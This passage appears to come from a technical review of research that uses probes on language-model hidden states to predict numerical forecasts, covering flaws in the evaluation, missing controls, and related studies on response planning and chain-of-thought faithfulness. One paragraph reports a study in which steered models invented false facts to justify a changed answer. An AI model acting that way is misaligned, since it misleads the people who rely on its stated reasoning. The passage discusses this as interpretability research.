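A simple workaround would be to divide the series by a power of ten before giving it to the model, then multiply the prediction by the same power. Dividing by a million, for example, could turn a series around three billion into one around 3,000, well inside the training range. But this may change the model's forecast, since the model can use the original scale to infer what kind of data it has been given.

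Another option is to predict the order relative to the last value in the prompt. A series that stays around three billion and one that stays around three would both have a relative order of 0, and the probe would need a new class only if the next value were much larger or smaller than the last. The hidden states for very large numbers could still differ from those the probe was trained on. Piskorz and colleagues tested neither option.

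Zero remains a problem in both designs because it has no order of magnitude. Zeros are common in real counts, as in the sunspot record, which includes months with no sunspots.

### A wrong order inside the training range

Even when the correct order is available, choosing the wrong one can ruin an interval. Suppose 90% of the model's answers to a prompt lie between 850 and 890, with 5% below and 5% above. The probe predicts the correct scaled values, 8.5 for the lower end and 8.9 for the upper end. Each end has its own order classifier, so there are several ways to go wrong:

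| Order for the lower end | Order for the upper end | Interval | Answers inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 2 (correct) | 850 to 890 | 90% |
| 3 | 3 | 8,500 to 8,900 | Almost none |
| 2 (correct) | 3 | 850 to 8,900 | 95% |
| 3 | 2 (correct) | 8,500 to 890 | None, because the ends are reversed |

This assumes that the scaled values stay the same when the order changes. In the third row, the mistake raises coverage from 90% to 95% but makes the interval about 200 times too wide. Average coverage can therefore look acceptable when intervals that are far too wide offset others that miss everything. Interval widths on real data would reveal this, but the paper gives only coverage and the error of the median.

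Real series can also cross a power of ten repeatedly. Daily births in the United States are usually close to 10,000, so the correct order alternates between 3 and 4. The synthetic probe for the median was trained without examples of order 4, so on days with more than 10,000 births it would have to combine order 3 with a scaled value slightly above 10. The probe might extrapolate that far, since this is a much smaller extrapolation than the one for three billion.

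The number of decimal places may also mislead the synthetic probe, because in its training data it indicates the order of magnitude. For a real series with values around 5 and one decimal place, a probe that relied on this pattern would predict values about a thousand times too large.

Piskorz and colleagues don't report how often the order classifiers were right on real data. Giving this figure for each dataset would show directly how many failures come from the order and how many from the scaled value.

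### Overlapping windows in the random split

The good results on familiar data may partly reflect how the researchers divided their windows. They cut 120 windows from each synthetic series, so the 33,600 windows for each range come from only 280 series. This fits the paper's recipe, in which seven families of functions at four noise levels make 28 combinations, leaving ten horizontally stretched versions of each.

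These windows overlap heavily. The ten windows at each of the twelve lengths contain 2,200 values in total, but the series has only 120 points, so each point appears in about 18 windows on average.

Nothing in the paper suggests that the random split keeps windows from one series together. For a test window of 20 values, the same series produced 119 other windows, and a random split puts about 95 of them in the training set. On average, about one of the 119 ends at the same point as the test window. The two prompts then have the same final values, including the noise, and the model is likely to give similar answers to both. The later filtering removes some of these related windows, but many must remain in the larger datasets.

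Even windows that don't overlap share an amplitude and vertical shift if they come from the same series, so a probe that recognised the series could often predict the order of magnitude and approximate value without reading the model's answer. The probe is easily large enough to memorise 280 series per range.

The random split for the first probe in the real-data test also puts windows from the same series in both the training and test data. With up to 120 windows per series, the 45,000 windows could come from as few as 375 series. The 88.5% is therefore probably too high as an estimate for new series, even ones from a familiar dataset.

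Leaving whole datasets out of training avoids this. The test windows then share no series with the training windows, and often differ from them in unit, typical size and pattern. It is also closer to how someone would use a finished probe, on data its developers had never seen.

Comparing the first two rows of the table can't show how much of the loss comes from unfamiliar kinds of data and how much from removing the overlap. A test that left out whole series but kept other series from the same dataset in training would separate the two. If coverage stayed near 88.5%, the overlap would hardly matter, but if it fell to about 82%, the overlap would explain most of the difference.

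The 82.1% is also less certain than its standard error of 0.2 points suggests. That error is small because it is calculated from thousands of windows, but results for windows from the same dataset tend to be correlated, and there are only 31 datasets. If coverage had a standard deviation of 20 points between datasets, an average over 31 equally weighted datasets would have a standard error of about 3.6 points. The actual weights are very unequal, because a Monash dataset with 50 series can supply 6,000 windows, while a dataset with one series supplies at most 120. Coverage on a single new dataset could be far above or below the average.

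### Other language models

A probe trained on one language model can't be used directly on another. The hidden states of Llama-3.2-3B have 3,072 entries, so its last eight layers give 24,576 inputs, while a probe for Llama-2-7B takes 32,768. Llama-3-8B has hidden states of the right size, but training gave their entries different meanings. Piskorz and colleagues state that each architecture or tokeniser needs a new probe.

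It is less clear whether a probe would still work after its model is trained further. Fine-tuning often changes a model's weights only slightly, so the old probe might need little or no retraining. The study includes several related Llama models but reports no test of a probe on a model other than the one it was trained on.

Changing the sampling settings can also require new labels. At a lower temperature, the model chooses its most probable tokens more often, so its answers vary less. A quantile probe trained on samples at a temperature of 1.0 would then predict intervals that are too wide, although the greedy output would stay the same.

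Piskorz and colleagues report the length and real-data tests only for Llama-2-7B, and the largest of their five models has eight billion parameters. The probe also requires access to a model's hidden states, which outside users don't have for most commercial models.

### Several steps ahead, tables and text

All the experiments predict only the next value in the series. Many users need several future values, such as sales for each of the next twelve months. The hidden states at the final comma may contain information about later values, but the study didn't test this.

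A user could add the predicted median to the prompt as though it were a real value, run the model again and repeat this for each month. The intervals would then be too narrow because they ignore the uncertainty about earlier months. Suppose the model predicts that each value equals the previous one plus a normally distributed random change with constant variance. The variance for the second month is then twice that for the first. An interval based on a single assumed value for the first month leaves out half of this variance, so a 95% interval would cover only about 83% of the model's distribution for the second month.

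The study does not appear to have been independently replicated so far. In related work on longer stretches of a series, *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) reports that a linear probe on a frozen language model's hidden states can produce realistic time-series trajectories, although its training data did not pair texts with series. The paper examines why models trained on language can learn to forecast, but doesn't test whether a probe recovers the numbers that a particular model is about to write.

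Piskorz and colleagues name tables as another possible extension. A prompt might list the size, age and price of several houses and end just before the last price, where the same kind of probe could read the hidden states. However, the price depends on relationships between columns, and the last number in the prompt might be the house's age. A probe that had learned to predict values close to the preceding numbers would do badly.

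Text creates similar difficulties. One advantage of a language model is that the prompt can include context, such as a shop's closure for repairs next month, but the prompts in the study contain only numbers. Zhu, Zhuang and colleagues predicted distributions from text, including Airbnb descriptions, but they fine-tuned the language model on real outcomes. *Revealing economic facts* starts from the hypothesis that hidden states contain knowledge about firms and regions that a model can't retrieve in words, so a probe trained on such facts could differ from the model's own answer.

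The probe may also fail on models that write out their reasoning before giving a number. It reads the hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the reasoning begins, and the model may reach its forecast only through the steps it writes afterwards. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B usually reasons first, but in this study it continued the series directly. When it does reason first, a probe might have to wait until the reasoning is finished, which would remove much of the time saving.

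## Does the probe read the answer or compute it?

An accurate probe shows that the model's answer is predictable from the hidden states, but not how much of the work the probe does itself. For the prompt "118.2, 119.9, 121.7,", the hidden states at the final comma could contain:

- the answer the model is about to write, such as 123.4, which the probe only has to turn into an ordinary number
- partial results, such as the last value and the latest rise of 1.8, which the probe combines into an answer
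- the three values themselves, from which the probe makes its own forecast

All three can be partly true. Which one dominates hardly matters to someone who only wants forecasts using little compute, but it affects what we can conclude about language models from the results. Piskorz and colleagues suggest that much of a model's "reasoning" about a number happens while it processes the prompt, and that generation mainly outputs the result. This is right if the hidden states contain the answer, but if the probe makes its own forecast, its accuracy tells us little about when the model makes one.

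In principle, a probe can succeed wherever the hidden states preserve the prompt. The prompt fully determines the model's probabilities, so a large enough probe with enough training data could learn to calculate the model's mean from the series alone. The practical question is whether a probe with 34 million weights, trained on about 14,000 windows, does this.

### How close an independent forecaster would come

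At first sight, the errors for series between −1 and 1 suggest that the probe reads the answer. Its MSE against the model's mean is 0.0061, about a ninth of the MSE between the model's mean and the true next value (0.0555). If the probe made its own forecasts, one might expect them to scatter around the true value, and so to differ from the model's mean about as much as the true value does.

Noise undermines this argument. Suppose a series' next value would be 0.50 without noise but is 0.80 with it. The model might forecast 0.52, and a statistical method with no access to the model might forecast 0.47. The squared difference between the two forecasts is 0.0025, while the model's squared error is 0.0784. The statistical forecast is much closer to the model's forecast than the model's forecast is to the true value, because both forecasts are near the noise-free value. Training the probe on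 the model's answers instead of the true values also brings its predictions closer to those answers.

The missing figure is the MSE of an independent forecaster against the model's mean. Piskorz and colleagues compared a Gaussian process with the true values (MSE 0.0717) but not with the model. If both figures come from the same test windows, its MSE against the model's mean could be anywhere from 0.001 to 0.25.

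How closely an independent forecaster could match the model's mean depends on how much of the model's error is unavoidable. If U is the MSE of the best possible forecast from the window, that forecast has an MSE of 0.0555 − U against the model's mean. The way the series is generated puts a rough lower limit of 0.029 on U. About 0.013 of this comes from the added noise and about 0.016 from the series of random numbers, although later filtering changes these proportions. U must be higher than this limit, because a few noisy values aren't enough to determine the exact shape of a wave.

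The table shows what different values of U would mean. The last column is the correlation between the probe's and the model's errors after subtracting the unavoidable error that all forecasters share.

| Unavoidable error (U) | MSE of the best possible forecast against the model's mean | Correlation of the remaining errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.029 | 0.0265 | 0.89 |
| 0.040 | 0.0155 | 0.81 |
| 0.050 | 0.0055 | 0.48 |

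If U is 0.029, the probe is much closer to the model's mean than an ideal forecaster would be, and it repeats most of the model's avoidable mistakes. This would be good evidence that it gets information from the hidden states beyond the series itself. If U is 0.050, an ideal forecaster without access to the model would be closer to the model's mean than the probe is. The two would be equally close at about 0.049, and the published results don't show whether U is above or below that.

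The series of random numbers offer a simple way to test whether the probe reads the model's answer or computes its own. Since these series have no pattern to forecast, a sensible independent forecaster would always predict a value near the middle of the range. A language model may still respond to chance patterns and forecast a higher or lower value. If the probe's predictions move away from the middle along with the model's, the probe is less likely to be making its own forecast. Piskorz and colleagues don't give separate results for these series.

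### Which controls the researchers ran

Several other experiments could separate the explanations:

| Control | Expected result if the probe does most of the work | Run on the time series? |
|---|---|---|
| Train the same probe on the raw series | About the same accuracy | Not reported |
| Use hidden states from early layers | High accuracy as soon as the series is readable | Only layers 16 to 32 |
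| Use an untrained network of the same design | About the same accuracy | Not reported |
| Train on random or shuffled labels | Possibly high accuracy on random labels | Not reported |
| Predict the model's own errors | Little success beyond errors common to all forecasters | Not reported |

The raw-series probe would be the most direct test. Its input would be up to 40 numbers instead of 32,768 hidden-state entries, and it would use the same labels, so it would need no new samples from the model. An MSE close to 0.006 would mean the probe doesn't need the language model's hidden states. If the MSE were 0.02, the hidden states would contain information that a network of this size can't easily compute from the series, though that information could still be partial results rather than a finished answer.

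An untrained network has random weights. It still mixes the earlier values into the final comma's hidden state, but it has never learned to forecast. If a probe on its hidden states did well, the probe would have to be doing the forecasting.

A researcher could probe from the early layers onward to find the layer where the last value, the window average and the model's answer each first become readable. If the answer became readable much later than the inputs, as in the operand test for sums, the model would probably have done some of the forecasting in between. The probe's accuracy for the greedy output on the time series varied little between layers 16 and 32. This could mean that the answer is mostly ready by layer 16, or that the probe can work it out from the inputs at any of these layers.

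The last control in the table is easier to apply to arithmetic, where mistakes are unambiguous. In Sun and colleagues' addition experiment, the probe matched the digit the model wrote 92% of the time, whereas a probe that added the numbers correctly would have matched it only about half the time. However, the hidden states had to contain that digit because it was the next token. For a time series, the equivalent test would be to predict the difference between the model's mean and a good independent forecast.

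### Control tasks

Researchers who probe for grammar met the same problem earlier. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) explain that a probe's results depend on its own ability to learn as well as on the hidden states it reads. To measure the probe's contribution, they give it a control task that only the probe itself can learn.

A control task measures how well a probe can memorise each word's label. For a probe that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on, the researcher assigns every word in the vocabulary a random label and relabels the text accordingly. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains that this is useful because a probe can label "walk" correctly by memorising that it is usually a verb, without using any information about its role in the sentence. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus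 the accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than MLP probes with similar accuracy, which is a reason for caution about large MLP probes.

A useful control task would assign a random number to each original time series and use it as the label for every window cut from that series. The random split probably puts windows from the same series in both the training and test data, so a probe that recognises the series could score well on this task. Its score would show how much that recognition could contribute to the real accuracy. Shuffling the labels of individual windows would be less informative, because a probe of any size would have a high test error. It might memorise the shuffled labels of its training windows, but it would have no rule to apply to new ones.

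*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses two controls of this kind. Its probes predict which hidden states from a written solution will lead a model to the right answer when transplanted into another run. Success depends partly on how early in the solution a state occurs, so one control gives all states at the same position the same random label. The other shuffles the real labels within each position. The study scores the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. On average, the real probes' AUROC was higher than the shuffled controls' by 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

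A similar control for time series would shuffle the model's answers only among windows with nearly the same average and last value. Any accuracy the probe kept after the shuffle would come from the rough level of the series, while the accuracy it lost would depend on more specific information.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because the best model for one is a pure memoriser, so the task may look nothing like natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where selectivity was misleading. A probe based on prompting scored 74.48% on random word labels, only 19.80 percentage points below its score on the real task. That gap would make it the least selective probe in the study, although another test had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that the hidden states can't help with random labels.

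A probe for numerical forecasts could be highly selective even if it computes the forecast itself from the series, because forecasting follows rules that carry over to new windows, while random labels follow no such rules. High selectivity is therefore weaker evidence here than in the general case, where it indicates that the hidden states encode the property being probed, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models. A control task can rule out memorisation, but only the other controls can rule out forecasting by the probe.

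### Why decodable does not mean used

Even if the hidden states contain the complete answer, the model might not use that copy. According to *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), linear probes test whether information is present in the hidden states, independently of whether the model uses it for its predictions. In the addition study by Zhu and colleagues, for example, a probe could read the value of the first two digits of a number, but changing that value didn't affect the answer as expected.

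To find out what the model uses, researchers have to change the hidden states and see whether the output changes. One possible experiment uses two series, which the model normally continues with 123.4 and 187.2. The researcher runs the model on the second series, but replaces the final comma's hidden states at every layer with those from the first series. Both answers start with a 1, so the first token can't distinguish them. When the model writes the remaining digits, it can use both the replaced hidden states and the values of the second series. If it writes 123.4, the comma's hidden states determine the whole number. If it writes 187.2, the model works out the later digits from the series when it reaches them, regardless of what a probe can read at the comma.

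Piskorz and colleagues report no experiment of this kind. Chowdhury and colleagues did a related transplant for the step between two numbers, and *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) describes one for arithmetic problems. In the second study, the researchers took the hidden states of single tokens from a written solution and inserted them at the end of the prompt in a run where the model had to answer the same question directly. The transplanted states were often sufficient to produce the right answer, even when the written solution was wrong. This shows that the model can use the information in those states, which a probe alone couldn't have shown.

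Another method is to push the hidden states along the probe's direction, as Zhu and colleagues did with a linear probe. The MLP probes in the time-series study have no single direction for all prompts, so the researcher would have to calculate one for each prompt. The experiment should also include random pushes of the same size, because any large change to the hidden states can alter the number the model writes.

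### Reading something other than the model's answer

In *Revealing economic facts*, Marcus Buckmann, Quynh Anh Nguyen and Ed Hill trained probes that gave better answers than the model. They gave language models unfinished sentences such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was" and fitted a ridge regression to the hidden state at the last token, mostly using layer 25 of Llama 3 8B. They used the true statistics as labels, not the model's answers.

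The probe ranked counties, regions and firms more accurately than the model's written answers on most variables. The gap was largest for obscure statistics, such as the share of mortgages at least 90 days overdue. The model's answers to such questions tended to cluster on a few values, while the probe's estimates varied more smoothly. Population was an exception, because the model could recall the exact figure for many counties.

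As with the comparisons of two numbers, the probe had labelled examples that the model did not, but 25 were enough for it to beat the model's written answers on most variables. The researchers also kept all the counties of each US state in the same part of the data, which avoids much of the overlap that affects the time-series windows.

These probes are often more accurate than the model's answer, so they can't simply be reading it. The hidden states may contain a better estimate that the model fails to write down. Or they may contain general knowledge about a place, such as whether it is rich or rural, which the regression learns to relate to each statistic.

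Two results favour the view that the probe computes the answer. When the researchers used prompts that contained only the name and year, such as "Orange County, California in 2019", the probe did as well on most variables for US firms as it did when the prompt named the statistic. It did worse on the regional data, so naming the statistic does help there. Probes trained on some variables and tested on others usually did worse than the model's written answers, which suggests that the model doesn't keep its estimate of the requested statistic in a single place in the hidden states.

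Training on the model's own answers worked better. Buckmann and colleagues used those answers as labels for the statistic they wanted to predict, along with true values for the other statistics. The network they trained this way beat the written answers by an average of 7.2 percentage points in rank correlation. A probe can therefore learn partly from a model's answers and still be more accurate than those answers. When the time-series probe's prediction differs from the model's answer, it also tends to differ in the direction of the true value, which would be surprising if the probe only copied a finished answer.

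### Response planning

Language models may also prepare other features of their output in advance. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, trained MLP probes on hidden states from the prompt to predict six properties of the coming response:

- its length
- the number of reasoning steps
- which animal appears in a story
- which option the model chooses after an explanation
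- whether its answer to a hard question is correct
- whether its verdict on a factual claim is correct

The probes did better than chance on all six properties, in four chat models with seven or eight billion parameters and in their base versions. They needed at most 128 units, a quarter the size of each network in the time-series probe. They also kept some of their accuracy on new datasets, for example when the researchers trained them on school mathematics and tested them on harder competition problems.

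Dong and colleagues conclude from this that the models plan their responses. But their definition almost guarantees that conclusion, because it counts any probe that predicts a property better than chance as evidence of planning. A hard mathematics problem needs more steps than an easy one, so a probe that detects difficulty can predict the number of steps even if the model has planned none of them, and it would also work on new problems. Merzouk and colleagues' study of answer length suggests that such effects can be large, since the length and words of the prompt alone gave about half of their probe's improvement.

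The choice of an animal is harder to explain this way, unless the prompt makes some animals more likely than others. To show planning, researchers would have to change the hidden states and find that the model writes about a different animal, but the evidence in this study comes from probing.

For two of the properties, Dong and colleagues measured probe accuracy throughout the response. It was high at the start, fell in the middle and rose near the end. They interpret this as early planning, then a focus on the next few words, then a clearer representation of the outcome. But they appear to have applied probes trained on the prompt to later positions without retraining them, so the dip could also mean that the same information is encoded differently in the middle of a response.

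Base models' estimates of their own response lengths had almost no rank correlation with the actual lengths, and most chat models did only slightly better. The probes were much more accurate. Either the hidden states contain a plan that the model can't describe, or the probes have learned a relationship between prompts and lengths that the model doesn't use.

### Answers that depend on unwritten reasoning

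A model that reasons in text first may not have started its calculation by the end of the prompt, but for some questions a probe can already predict the answer there. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested five models on four kinds of yes-or-no question, using linear probes on the last token before the reasoning. On three of the tasks, such as judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible, the AUROC was above 0.9 in all but one case. On logical deduction, where written reasoning generally helped the models most, it was only 0.69 to 0.88.

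Cox and colleagues then added the probe's direction to the hidden states while the model wrote its reasoning. This changed the final answer more often than adding random directions of the same size did, and the model sometimes invented false facts to support the new answer. The direction therefore affects the answer, but because they added it at every token after the prompt, the experiment doesn't show that the hidden state before the reasoning had already determined the answer.

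However, probes may not find the answer early when a question requires several steps of calculation. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, trained probes on 12 tasks. In one, the model must find the last digit of the largest sum that a subsequence of a list can have. In another, it must decide whether a digit occurs an odd or even number of times. At the start of the reasoning, the probes were close to chance on both. In the counting task, the probability of the right answer stayed near 50% until the model had counted the last digit, then rose above 90%. On easier tasks, the early hidden states gave a rough indication of the answer, which Xu and colleagues attribute to pattern matching rather than a precise plan.

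A probe in the middle of the reasoning may also read the wrong thing. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several candidate answers. They looked at the token just before the model first mentioned a wrong candidate, in solutions that went on to reach the right answer. A probe for the candidate about to appear was 96.6% accurate, while a probe for the final answer was 22.1% accurate, close to the 18.6% expected by chance. The final answer became readable only shortly before the model wrote it in its conclusion:

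| Position | Accuracy of the final-answer probe |
|---|---|
| End of the prompt | 17.8% |
| 16 tokens before the answer | 18.2% |
| 4 tokens before | 39.3% |
| 1 token before | 85.7% |

Han and colleagues added an artificial answer signal to the hidden states to check that the probe could detect an answer. The probe found it even at a tenth of full strength, although the model's own signal might take another form. The pattern also did not hold in an experiment with Qwen3-8B, which used general-knowledge questions and a different kind of probe. There, the final answer was easier to read than the next candidate. The two experiments differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear.

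A forecasting model that reasons first could have the same problem. It might write that repeating the last value would give 121.7, then adjust for the trend and answer 123.4. An accurate probe applied just before the first number might read 121.7 rather than the final answer. This confusion can't arise in the experiments of Piskorz and colleagues, because the next number the model writes is its answer.

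A probe can predict a model's average answer before the answer in any particular run is determined. If a model's reasoning leads it to 100 in half of its runs and to 140 in the other half, a probe trained on squared error would predict 120 from the prompt. This would accurately estimate the model's mean answer, even if the choice between 100 and 140 depended entirely on reasoning the model had not yet written.
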